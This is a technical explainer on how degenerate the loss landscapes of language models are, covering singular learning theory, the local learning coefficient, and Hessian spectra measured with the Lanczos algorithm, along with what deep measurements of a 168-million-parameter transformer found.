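# How degenerate the loss landscapes of real language models are, measured directly

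## What it means for a loss landscape to be degenerate

The loss landscape of a neural network is its loss as a function of all its parameters, which number in the hundreds of millions or billions for a large language model. The landscape is degenerate at a trained model if the parameters can be changed in some direction without the loss rising, or with the loss rising more slowly than it would at the bottom of an ordinary bowl. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes statistical learning in models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. In this theory, degeneracy rather than the number of parameters measures how complex a trained network is. Researchers in developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a network during training, rely on that claim when they take changes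 in the geometry of the loss as signs of changes inside a model. Measuring how degenerate the landscapes of real language models are requires some definitions that everyday talk of "flat" minima tends to blur.

### The loss and its curvature

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its parameters, a list θ of d numbers, determine how it calculates these probabilities. The cross-entropy loss per token is the average of −log p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss would be zero for a model that was always certain and always right, and log 8,192, about 9.0, for one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. No model reaches zero on real text, because earlier words do not determine the next one. Part of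 the loss is therefore the entropy of the text, and the rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. As Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, the theory concerns the population loss, an average over everything the source of the text could produce, but in practice one computes the average over a finite sample.

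Training lowers the loss by small steps against the gradient, the list of its d first derivatives. Along the way engineers save copies of θ, and each copy is a checkpoint. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, for instance, trained a model of 168 million parameters and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. Near a checkpoint, a small change δ in the parameters alters the loss as follows:

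L(θ+δ) = L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third order and higher

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. For the model just mentioned, H would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries, too many to write out. It has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue h_i gives the curvature along the i-th one. A step of length t in that direction contributes ½h_i t² to the loss. If h_i is large and positive, the loss curves upwards sharply, and if h_i is zero, there is no curvature. If h_i is negative, the loss curves downwards, which can happen at a checkpoint because training normally stops short of a true minimum.

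For cross-entropy the Hessian splits into two pieces. The network first computes a score z_k for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities p_k. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters, and let y_k be 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Differentiating the loss twice, as in a lemma of *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026), gives for each predicted token

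H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k

and one then averages over tokens. The piece with J in it is the Gauss–Newton matrix, G. It has a simple reading: δᵀGδ is the variance, under the model's own probabilities, of the changes that the step δ makes in the scores. A variance is never negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues. It is zero only if the step shifts every score by the same amount, and an equal shift leaves the softmax probabilities as they were. A zero eigenvalue of G therefore marks a change of parameters that alters no prediction on the data, at least to first order.

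For this loss, G is also the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's distribution responds to its parameters. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) derives the equality from the fact that the second derivative of the loss with respect to the scores does not depend on which token came next. The equality holds when the labels come from the model. The "empirical Fisher" is a different matrix that uses the labels in the data, and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) points to cases where the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the true Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian.

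The other piece, the remainder, multiplies the model's errors by the second derivatives of the scores, and it can have either sign. The errors p_k − y_k do not vanish on a single token of real text. But averaged over all the tokens that might follow a given context, they become the model's probabilities minus the true ones, so the remainder would disappear if the model predicted the true distribution exactly, which no language model does. Meterez and colleagues drop the remainder from their quadratic approximation of the loss because its negative curvature could make the approximation decrease without bound, and they leave closer study of it to later work. Anyone comparing published eigenvalues has to check which of the two matrices they belong to.

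### Regular and singular models

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix never has a zero eigenvalue, and singular otherwise. Much of classical statistics assumes regularity, including the result that uncertainty about the parameters takes a Gaussian shape with enough data. Watanabe says that models with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules are in general singular, and these include nearly everything now called machine learning. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) finds that the Fisher matrix of feedforward ReLU networks is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

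One source of degeneracy in transformers, the architecture of today's language models, is the attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. Each head contains a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, and only their product affects the output, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Multiplying W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse therefore leaves the output unchanged. This gives a head of width 64 a total of 64², or 4,096, independent directions in which the loss is exactly flat. The 168-million-parameter model above has 12 layers of 16 heads, so at the usual width of 64 per head it has 786,432 such directions, just under half a percent of its parameter count.

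These directions exist whatever the model has learned, so one line of algebra is enough to show that a transformer is singular. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, calls such generic symmetries "kind of boring". He is interested in the further degeneracies, which can differ between solutions in different regions of the landscape and which Bayesian learning trades off against accuracy. The open question is how much degeneracy a trained model has beyond what its architecture guarantees.

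### The volume law and four examples

To compare kinds of degeneracy one needs a number, and singular learning theory gets it from volume. Take a local minimum of the population loss and a small ball around it that contains no lower point. Let V(ε) be the volume of those parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The theorem that Urdshals and colleagues cite for this holds for every non-negative analytic function, with λ a rational number and m a positive integer. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call λ the local learning coefficient, or LLC; m is its multiplicity. At a regular minimum λ is d/2, its largest possible value, and a lower λ means a larger volume of acceptable parameters near the minimum. When m is 1 and the tolerance ε is already small, halving ε adds λ bits to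 the information needed to pin down the region of acceptable parameters.

The curvature of a regular bowl affects only the constant c. This is deliberate, because measuring a parameter in units ten times smaller reduces its curvature a hundredfold and changes c, although the model is the same. The exponent does not change, and Lau and colleagues prove that this holds under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

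Four simple functions, each with its minimum at the origin, show what the exponent measures. In each, u and v range from −1 to 1.

For the loss u² + v², the parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε in the area is 1, so λ = 1. This is half the number of parameters, and the minimum is regular.

For (u+v)², the condition is |u+v| < √ε, which describes a diagonal strip of area 4√ε − ε, so λ = ½. The Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and changing u and v by equal and opposite amounts leaves the loss unchanged. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses this function to illustrate two parameters that the data constrain only through their sum.

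For the one-parameter loss u⁴, the region with loss below ε is the interval |u| < ε^¼, which has length 2ε^¼, so λ = ¼. The second derivative at the origin is zero, even though the origin is the only minimum.

For u²v², the condition is |uv| < √ε, which gives a four-pointed star along the two axes. In the quadrant where u and v are positive, every v up to 1 satisfies this when u is below √ε, which gives an area of √ε. For larger u, v must stay below √ε/u, and integrating that bound from u = √ε to 1 adds ½√ε log(1/ε). The four quadrants have a total area of 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The logarithmic term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

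| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Where the loss is zero | λ | m | Share of the range with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Share below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2, 2 | a point | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| (u+v)² | 4, 0 | a line | ½ | 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| u⁴ | 0 | a point | ¼ | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| u²v² | 0, 0 | two crossing lines | ½ | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |

Half the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian equals λ for u² + v² and (u+v)², but not for u⁴ or u²v², where it gives zero at the origin. At another minimum of u²v², such as u = ½ and v = 0, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue, although λ is ½ at both points. Ji and colleagues prove that λ equals half the rank of the Hessian when the first derivatives of the model's predictions keep the same rank throughout a neighbourhood. Otherwise, half the rank is only a lower bound on λ, and the upper bound is still d/2.

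Watanabe's general method for computing λ is to find new coordinates x_j in which the excess loss is a single product of even powers, x_j^(2k_j), and the volume element is multiplied by factors |x_j|^(a_j). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (a_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The function u²v² already has this form, and both of its ratios are ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. For u² + v², substituting v = us turns the loss into u²(1 + s²) and the volume element into |u| du ds, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Such coordinates always exist, but nobody knows how to find them for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ for language models by random sampling.

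### Flat, slowly rising and nearly flat directions

The word "flat" commonly covers three situations that the volume law keeps apart.

A direction is exactly flat if the parameters can move along it for some distance, perhaps on a curve, without changing the loss. Such a direction adds nothing to λ. Examples are the line u + v = 0 and the value–output directions of an attention head.

Along other directions the loss rises, but more slowly than a quadratic, as u⁴ does. Such directions occur even in ordinary statistical models. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives an example in which the model picks one of two coins with equal probability, tosses it twice and counts the heads, while the data actually come from a single fair coin. One of the model's two parameters pushes the coins' biases apart in opposite directions. This leaves the average number of heads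 unchanged and alters only the spread, in proportion to the square of the parameter. The KL divergence grows as the square of that change, and so as the fourth power of the parameter. Its leading terms are θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴. Kurumadani's formula gives λ = ¾, with ½ from the ordinary direction and ¼ from the quartic one. If 2λ is taken as the effective number of parameters, a direction along which the divergence rises as the power 2k counts as 1/k of a parameter. *Dead Directions* (2026) reports a numerical estimate of 0.253 ± 0.004 for a small linear network with one quartic direction, where the same rule gives λ = 0.25.

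A direction can be nearly flat without being degenerate in the strict sense. Consider the loss 10⁻¹²u², where u ranges from −1 to 1. Few numerical methods could distinguish its second derivative from zero, and moving u across its whole range changes the loss by at most 10⁻¹². But once ε is below 10⁻¹², the low-loss interval has length 2 × 10⁶√ε, so the exponent is ½, the same as for a steep parabola. A landscape made up of a million such directions would be regular, with λ = 500,000.

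The strict definition takes the limit as ε goes to zero, which no experiment reaches. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. At tolerances well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2ε^¼, and the volume shrinks with exponent ¼. At tolerances well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2√ε/c, and the exponent is ½. If c = 0.01, the exponent changes at a loss of around 10⁻⁸. A measurement at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would therefore show a direction that is degenerate at that scale but not in the limit. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to use the exponent at a finite scale for interpreting networks, since two functions that differ only by noise should count as one. They regard the choice of scale as an open problem.

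### Why the exponent matters

The importance of λ comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior distribution over parameters and, after n samples, weights each parameter by the exponential of −n times its loss. Parameters whose excess loss is much larger than 1/n have by then lost nearly all their weight. Those that survive fill a volume of about V(1/n), which by the volume law is roughly n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. Watanabe's theorem makes the argument exact. The free energy F, which is minus the log of the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data, satisfies

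F = nL_n(θ₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that stays bounded

where L_n is the loss on the n samples and θ₀ is the best parameter. Bayesian statisticians prefer the model with the lower free energy, so the formula sets accuracy against complexity, with λ as the price of complexity. In a regular model λ is d/2, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of 1978, which charges every parameter ½ log n. The same exponent governs prediction. If the model can represent the truth, its expected loss on a new sample exceeds the entropy of the data by about λ/n, as Kurumadani restates the result, where a regular model would pay d/(2n).

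In one of Watanabe's test cases, a linear map takes six inputs to six outputs through a hidden layer, and the true map has rank 3. With a hidden layer of width 3, the model has 36 parameters, and λ is 13.5 rather than 18, half the parameter count. The difference of 4.5 is half of nine, the number of entries in the 3-by-3 matrix that one can insert between the two layers and then undo, as in an attention head. Widening the hidden layer to 6 doubles the parameter count to 72, half of which is 36, but λ rises only to 17. According to *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026), counting parameters in a singular model over-penalises it by (d/2 − λ) log n. At the 500 samples of Watanabe's experiment, that is about 118 for the wider network, a very large error on a logarithmic scale.

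Applying these results to language models is not fully justified, because they are asymptotic in n and describe a Bayesian posterior, whereas language models are trained by gradient descent. Lau and colleagues say that λ's role in favoring some solutions over others is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it extends further. They are also unsure whether one of the theory's technical conditions, which holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution, is reasonable for real data. Another problem is that λ is defined at a minimum, and a checkpoint usually isn't at one. One can partly address this by replacing the training loss with the divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the model with altered parameters, which is zero at the checkpoint by construction. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a version with squared error, and Ji and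 colleagues propose one with the KL divergence, whose Hessian at the checkpoint is exactly the Fisher matrix. However, these versions concern the parameters that make the same predictions as the checkpoint, rather than all those that perform equally well.

Researchers have three ways of measuring degeneracy in a language model. The first is the spectrum, the list of eigenvalues h_i of the Hessian or the Gauss–Newton matrix, which shows how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The second is the effective dimension, the sum of h_i/(h_i + z), which estimates how many directions curve more than a chosen cutoff z. The third is an estimate of the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance is reduced. Researchers compute this estimate by drawing random parameters near the checkpoint and averaging the rise in loss.

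## How the Hessian spectrum of a large model is measured

At four bytes per entry, the Hessian of the 168-million-parameter model that Meterez and colleagues trained would take up about 113 petabytes, and that of a 70-billion-parameter model about 20 million petabytes. Nobody can store such a matrix, but it can be multiplied by a vector without being written out. Researchers measure the spectra of large language models by repeating this multiplication, and the number of repetitions largely determines how small an eigenvalue they can resolve.

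### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is a list of d numbers giving the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. The exact method, which Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, computes the gradient g, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates that number with respect to the parameters to get Hv. In *HessFormer*, a software package for computing such products, Granziol (2025) points out that the second differentiation doubles the memory needed for the network's intermediate results. It also needs a record of how the gradient was computed, which the usual systems for splitting a large model across GPUs discard.

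The alternative uses only ordinary gradients, at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ+εv) − ∇L(θ−εv)] / 2ε

Here v has length 1 and ε is a small step. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, work out how small the step should be. If it is too long, higher derivatives of the loss contaminate the result, with an error of up to Kε²/6, where K is the size of the gradient of the loss's third derivative along v. If it is too short, the two gradients are almost equal, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error, of order u‖∇L‖/ε, where u is the relative precision of the number format. The two errors balance at a step of about (u‖∇L‖/K)^⅓. For the two common formats, 32-bit floating point (fp32) and the coarser 16-bit bfloat16 (bf16), this gives:

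| Format | Relative precision u | Best step ε | Typical error in Hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| bf16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

These values hold when K and the gradient are of similar size. The usable steps were shorter on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Isolated large eigenvalues stood out for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, while at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. By the cube-root formula, if the best step is ten times shorter, K is a thousand times larger relative to the gradient.

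A finite step also averages the curvature over nearby points. Granziol and Juarev prove that the second difference of the loss along v is exactly a weighted average of the curvature between −ε and ε. A direction whose true eigenvalue is zero can therefore give a small positive reading. For example, the loss u⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, but the gradient formula returns 4ε² there, or 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a step of 10⁻³.

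To multiply v by the Gauss–Newton matrix, one multiplies it by J, then by diag(p) − ppᵀ, then by Jᵀ, again without storing any large matrix. Measuring each layer's block of the Hessian separately would take even less computation but would lose most of the information. When Granziol and Juarev compared the full product with the product from separate layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the relative error was 0.94 and the average cosine similarity was only 0.31.

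### The Lanczos algorithm

Suppose one draws a random direction of length 1 and writes it as a combination of the eigenvectors of H, with coefficients c_i. The squares c_i² add up to 1, and each is 1/d on average. Putting a weight of c_i² at each eigenvalue h_i therefore gives a randomly reweighted copy of the spectrum. The Lanczos algorithm, from 1950, approximates this copy with a few well-placed points:

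1. Draw a random vector q₁ of length 1, the probe.
2. Compute Hq_j and its component along q_j, which is α_j = q_j·Hq_j.
3. Subtract what lies along the current and previous vectors: r = Hq_j − α_j q_j − β_(j−1) q_(j−1), with no last term at the first step.
4. Let β_j be the length of r, set q_(j+1) = r/β_j, and return to step 2 until there have been m products.
5. Form the m-by-m matrix T with the α's on the diagonal and the β's on either side of it. Its eigenvalues are the Ritz values, and the squares of the first entries of its eigenvectors are their weights.

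Subtracting only two vectors is enough because H is symmetric. Chen (2024) shows in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* that Hq_j never involves vectors beyond q_(j+1), so T is zero below the diagonal just under the main one and, by symmetry, above the diagonal just over it. The Ritz values and weights then match all moments of the reweighted spectrum (averages of h, h², h³ and so on) up to order 2m−1. Multiplying a weight by d gives roughly the number of eigenvalues that its Ritz value represents. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature averages the results of this procedure over several random probes. Researchers plot the result as a set of spikes, smooth it into a density, or add up the weights to rank the eigenvalues by size.

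Suppose, for example, that H is a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues 10, 2, 0 and 0, and the probe q₁ is (½, ½, ½, ½), which gives each eigenvalue a weight of ¼. Then Hq₁ = (5, 1, 0, 0), and α₁ = 3, the mean of the eigenvalues. Subtracting 3q₁ from Hq₁ leaves (3.5, −0.5, −1.5, −1.5), whose length is √17, or 4.12. The second product gives α₂ = 123/17, or 7.24. The matrix T has rows (3, 4.12) and (4.12, 7.24), and its eigenvalues are 9.75 and 0.48.

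| Steps | Ritz values | Weights times 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9.75; 0.48 | 1.09; 2.91 |
| 3 | 10; 2; 0 | 1; 1; 2 |

After two steps, the algorithm estimates the largest eigenvalue almost correctly but represents the other three by a single value, 0.48, which is not close to any of them. After three steps, the answer is exact and the algorithm stops, because it can produce only as many Ritz values as there are distinct eigenvalues. The two zero eigenvalues appear as one Ritz value with double weight.

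If one of the zeros is changed to 0.01, the lower Ritz value after two steps moves from 0.483 to 0.487. After three steps, the lowest Ritz value is about 0.005 and has a weight of ½, because it combines a zero eigenvalue with the one at 0.01. Separating them takes a fourth step. A language model has hundreds of millions of eigenvalues or more, and nobody runs one step for each.

The weights also provide error bounds. Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021), in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, use the fact that the number of eigenvalues above a Ritz value is at least the sum of the weights of all larger Ritz values, and at most that sum plus the Ritz value's own weight. In the example after two steps, the number above 0.48 must lie between 1.09 and 4, and it is 2. Meterez and colleagues extend this to any threshold x with Gauss–Radau quadrature. They add one row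 and column to T and choose the new diagonal entry so that x is an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix. For x = 1, the two-step example then gives a count between 1.02 and 3.41. These bounds are guaranteed in exact arithmetic, but only for the spectrum as reweighted by the probe.

### How many probes and how much text

The reweighting is a minor problem. The distribution that Chen and colleagues derive implies that the weight a random probe gives to a group of k eigenvalues has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k), provided the group is a small part of the spectrum. For a single eigenvalue this is 141%, so a single probe cannot show whether a spike at the top represents one eigenvalue or three. For a group of a million it is 0.14%. Meterez and colleagues found one random probe sufficient, which is consistent with the formula for the crowded lower part of the spectrum.

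The amount of text used to compute each matrix–vector product varies widely. *WinQ* (2026), a study of training models at low numerical precision, estimates Hessian spectra from 200,000 tokens. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, needs only the largest eigenvalue, and its estimate was stable with about 500 training samples. Meterez and colleagues used 10 million tokens. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, rescaled as in their optimiser, they compared the resulting spectrum with one computed from 100 million tokens, and the two agreed even among the small eigenvalues.

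Measuring the spectrum on too little text can make a model look more degenerate than it is. Each predicted token adds a term to the Gauss–Newton matrix with rank at most the vocabulary size minus one. With the 8,192-token vocabulary of Meterez and colleagues, a sample of fewer than about 20,500 tokens would force some of the matrix's 168 million eigenvalues to be exactly zero. They used 10 million tokens. The sample size can also change the sign of some eigenvalues. When Granziol measured the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on its own training data, negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample grew.

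### Ghost eigenvalues

In exact arithmetic, each new Lanczos vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, even though the algorithm subtracts only its components along the last two. In floating-point arithmetic, this fails. Once a Ritz value has converged to a large eigenvalue, rounding errors reintroduce a small component along that eigenvector, and further multiplications by H amplify it until the same eigenvalue appears a second time. Numerical analysts call these copies ghosts. Granziol ran Lanczos on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without a correction for lost orthogonality, and several ghosts had appeared by step 25 without it. Granziol therefore advises staying below 20 steps, and often uses 10.

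Chen and colleagues report that practitioners get usable spectra without correcting for ghosts. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature* (2022) finds that Lanczos in finite precision does at least nearly as well as the rival method based on Chebyshev polynomials, and often much better. Some ghosts are easy to recognise by their tiny weights. One in Granziol's tests had a weight of about 10⁻²⁷, whereas the average weight of a real eigenvalue of that model would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The main drawback of ghosts is that they waste steps, since finding an old eigenvalue again adds no detail elsewhere in the spectrum.

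The fix is to keep every Lanczos vector and subtract the new vector's overlap with all of them at each step. Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence lost accuracy at around 100 steps in every number format they tried, so they stored all the vectors and subtracted the overlaps in two passes. Storing the vectors in 16-bit precision (fp16) reduced accuracy, while 64-bit was no better than 32-bit. Granziol and Juarev saw only minimal differences between bf16 and fp32 vectors on Pythia-160M, but they were judging the isolated large eigenvalues and the overall shape of the spectrum, which need less precision than the far tail.

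### Depth sets the resolution

The number of steps is the most important limit for measuring degeneracy. After m products, the algorithm can construct only vectors of the form p(H)q₁, where p is a polynomial of degree at most m. It can separate two eigenvalues only if some such polynomial takes clearly different values at them. By Markov's inequality for polynomials, a polynomial of degree m that stays between −1 and 1 from 0 to h₁, the largest eigenvalue, has a slope of at most 2m²/h₁ on that range. It is therefore nearly constant over any interval much shorter than h₁/m². This supports the rule of thumb Meterez and colleagues use, that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about h₁/m².

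With 10 steps, the limit is a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue. With the 1,200 steps that Meterez and colleagues took, it is about 1.4 million times smaller than that eigenvalue, and their error bands are consistent with this figure. This rule is a heuristic, and the guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for every symmetric matrix is much weaker. Under that guarantee, about 1,200 steps place the eigenvalues to within 1% of the whole range, on average. The error is smaller than this worst case for language models because few of their eigenvalues are large. *Improved Spectral Density Estimation via Explicit and Implicit Deflation* (2024) proves that Lanczos quadrature in effect removes the top eigenvalues first, so its error then scales with the largest remaining eigenvalue.

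The rule also overstates the resolution for the Hessian itself, which has eigenvalues on both sides of zero. Meterez and colleagues found wider error bands for the Hessian than for the Gauss–Newton matrix. They attribute this to the need to resolve both ends of the spectrum before the middle, which they say effectively halves the depth m. Halving m would move the limit from 1.4 million to 360,000 times below the largest eigenvalue. The resolution could be even coarser, because bounded polynomials are much less steep in the middle of their range than at its ends. If the eigenvalues filled the range from −h₁ to h₁ evenly, the resolution near zero would be only about h₁/m. The computed error bands are safer to rely on than either rule.

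Granziol measured a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in a run of only 10 steps, which gave ten Ritz values. On Wikipedia text, nine of them lie between about 4,000 and 82,000 in absolute value. Their weights add up to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, equivalent to about 50 of the 70 billion eigenvalues. The tenth Ritz value, 0.0145, represents all the others. On news text the corresponding value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and Granziol asks whether that is zero, noting that it is about ten times the precision of fp32. But rounding errors in computed eigenvalues scale with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and for this model they would be around 0.01 in fp32, so neither value is distinguishable from zero. The two values also don't show how the eigenvalues are spread, since one Ritz value gives little more than their average. Granziol leaves open whether the Hessian has low rank or just very many nearly flat directions,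 and remarks that in theory "quite flat and flat are very different".

Running more steps resolves smaller eigenvalues, but there is always a limit. The exactly flat directions in the attention heads of the 168-million-parameter model have eigenvalues of zero in the Gauss–Newton matrix, but even at 1,200 steps their weight is mixed with that of every other eigenvalue too small to resolve. Resolving eigenvalues down to 10⁻¹² of the largest would take about a million steps. In fp32, rounding error would interfere long before that, at roughly 10⁻⁷ of the largest eigenvalue, which the depth rule reaches at about 2,900 steps. No such measurement can distinguish a zero eigenvalue from a sufficiently small one, and a run of 10 or 20 steps gives almost no information about the region where degeneracy would lie.

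### What a measurement costs

Granziol and Juarev made Hessian-vector products practical for very large models by leaving the parameters split across GPUs. Each GPU shifts its share of the parameters by εv, and the system computes an ordinary gradient. Each GPU then shifts its share back by 2εv, and the system computes a second gradient. Each product therefore takes two gradient evaluations and a little arithmetic. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one product took 23.99 seconds and a full Lanczos step took 24.30. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, going from one GPU to eight cut the time per product from 12.4 to 2.16 seconds. For a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, a product took 22 seconds, compared with 90 seconds using HessFormer. In Granziol's earlier runs, each product took three hours on eight GPUs.

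Greater depth mainly requires more memory. Meterez and colleagues had to hold 1,200 vectors of 168 million numbers each, which took up about 750 GB spread over 16 H100 GPUs. Each of the 1,200 products also required passing 10 million tokens through the model, for a total of 12 billion, four times as many as the model saw in training. Since each product takes two gradient evaluations, one spectrum takes about eight times as much compute as training the model did. They ran 72 probes for their main set of nine checkpoints, testing four matrices per checkpoint and two starting vectors per matrix, one random and one equal to the gradient.

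They also tested the procedure on synthetic matrices with known eigenvalues. Two had eigenvalues that fell off as a power of their rank, and two copied the spectra estimated for the model. The relative error stayed small deep into the spectrum. This is good evidence that the method is accurate above its resolution limit, though the test can't show what the model's spectrum looks like below that limit.

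Nobody has run that many Lanczos steps on the largest models. Granziol and Juarev's biggest run, on OpenAI's open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters, took 10 Lanczos steps and kept only the vectors that the recurrence needed, with no correction for lost orthogonality. Storing 1,200 Lanczos vectors for a model of this size would take 576 terabytes. They saw no obvious signs of rounding problems in the result, but their error formula leaves out the rounding of the shifted parameters. A random unit vector in 120 billion dimensions has entries of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so their finite-difference step of 10⁻⁴ would change a typical parameter by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The fp32 numbers closest to a weight of 0.02 are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ away, so a change that small would normally round back to the original weight.

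## What the measured spectra of language models show

The first measured spectra came from networks small enough for exact calculation. In 2016 and 2017 Levent Sagun and colleagues computed the Hessian eigenvalues of small classifiers and found that most were close to zero, with a few large outliers. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues, and separately Vardan Papyan, later applied Lanczos quadrature to larger image classifiers and found the same pattern, with about one outlier per image class.

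Any degeneracy would lie in the bulk, but plots of this kind show little about it. On a linear axis, all eigenvalues below about a hundredth of the largest fall into a single peak at zero. Suppose a model has 168 million parameters and its i-th largest eigenvalue is h₁/i, where h₁ is the largest. All but the first hundred eigenvalues would be in the peak, even though none would be zero. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) fits a law of roughly this form to about the 1,000 largest eigenvalues of small vision networks, and describes estimates of the near-zero ones as very inaccurate.

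A language model is also a classifier, with the tokens of its vocabulary as classes. If the older findings on classifiers applied to language models, its spectrum would have thousands of outliers.

### Head and tail in a model of 168 million parameters

Meterez and colleagues made the deepest measurement by far, using 1,200 Lanczos steps. They trained the same 12-layer transformer three times on 3 billion tokens of web text, with batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and tuned the learning rate for each. They used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which kept the input and output layers to 10% of the parameters. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, those layers would have held 40%, a far larger share than in large models. They measured spectra after 10%, 50% and 100% of training.

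They measured each matrix with and without preconditioning. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. The preconditioned Hessian is P⁻¹H, where P is the diagonal matrix of these estimates. It has the same eigenvalues as the ordinary Hessian computed after multiplying each parameter by the square root of its entry in P. This rescaling can change the size of every nonzero eigenvalue but, by Sylvester's law of inertia, not how many are positive, negative or zero.

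At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum splits into a head and a tail at around rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. The eigenvectors in the head lie largely in the unembedding, the final layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token and holds only 5% of the parameters (8.4 million). So the old rule of one outlier per class seems to hold for language models too. Meterez and colleagues connect this pattern to neural collapse, in which a classifier's internal representations of each class gather around a single point late in training. The split disappears at a batch size of 1,024. Their explanation is that neural collapse aligns the unembedding's curvature with individual parameters, so Adam can cancel it completely when its gradients are accurate but only partly when they are noisy.

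Beyond the head, the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, h_i ∝ i^(−α). The exponent α is about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. Between ranks 100,000 and 10 million, the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues shrink by a factor of about 83 and the Hessian's by a factor of about 20. The tail eigenvectors are spread across layer types roughly in proportion to each type's parameter count.

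Meterez and colleagues call the tail of the spectrum universal. After they shifted the curves to meet at rank 1 million, the Gauss–Newton spectra from rank 100,000 to 10 million matched for all three batch sizes, with and without preconditioning. They also saw little change in any of the spectra between halfway through training and the end. The match under preconditioning is more interesting because eigenvalues depend on the units used to measure the parameters, so Adam's rescaling could easily have changed the curve's shape. However, the evidence comes from only three training runs of one architecture at one size, all with the same optimiser. Even the matrices without preconditioning include fixed factors for the learning rates of different layers.

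The two exponents differ because the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out part of the Hessian, called the remainder. Without preconditioning, the two matrices agree in the head of the spectrum at every batch size, and in the tail they agree best at a batch size of 1,024. The remainder matters most where the curvature is small, which is where one would look for degeneracy, so a count of nearly flat directions depends on which matrix is used.

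### How many directions the measurement resolved

Rank 10 million is only 6% of the way through the 168 million eigenvalues, and the measurement may not reach even that far. If the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues followed a power law with exponent 0.96 from the first one on, they would fall to the resolution limit, about 1.4 million times below h₁, at rank 2.6 million, or 1.5% of the way. This second estimate is rough because the largest eigenvalues follow a different curve.

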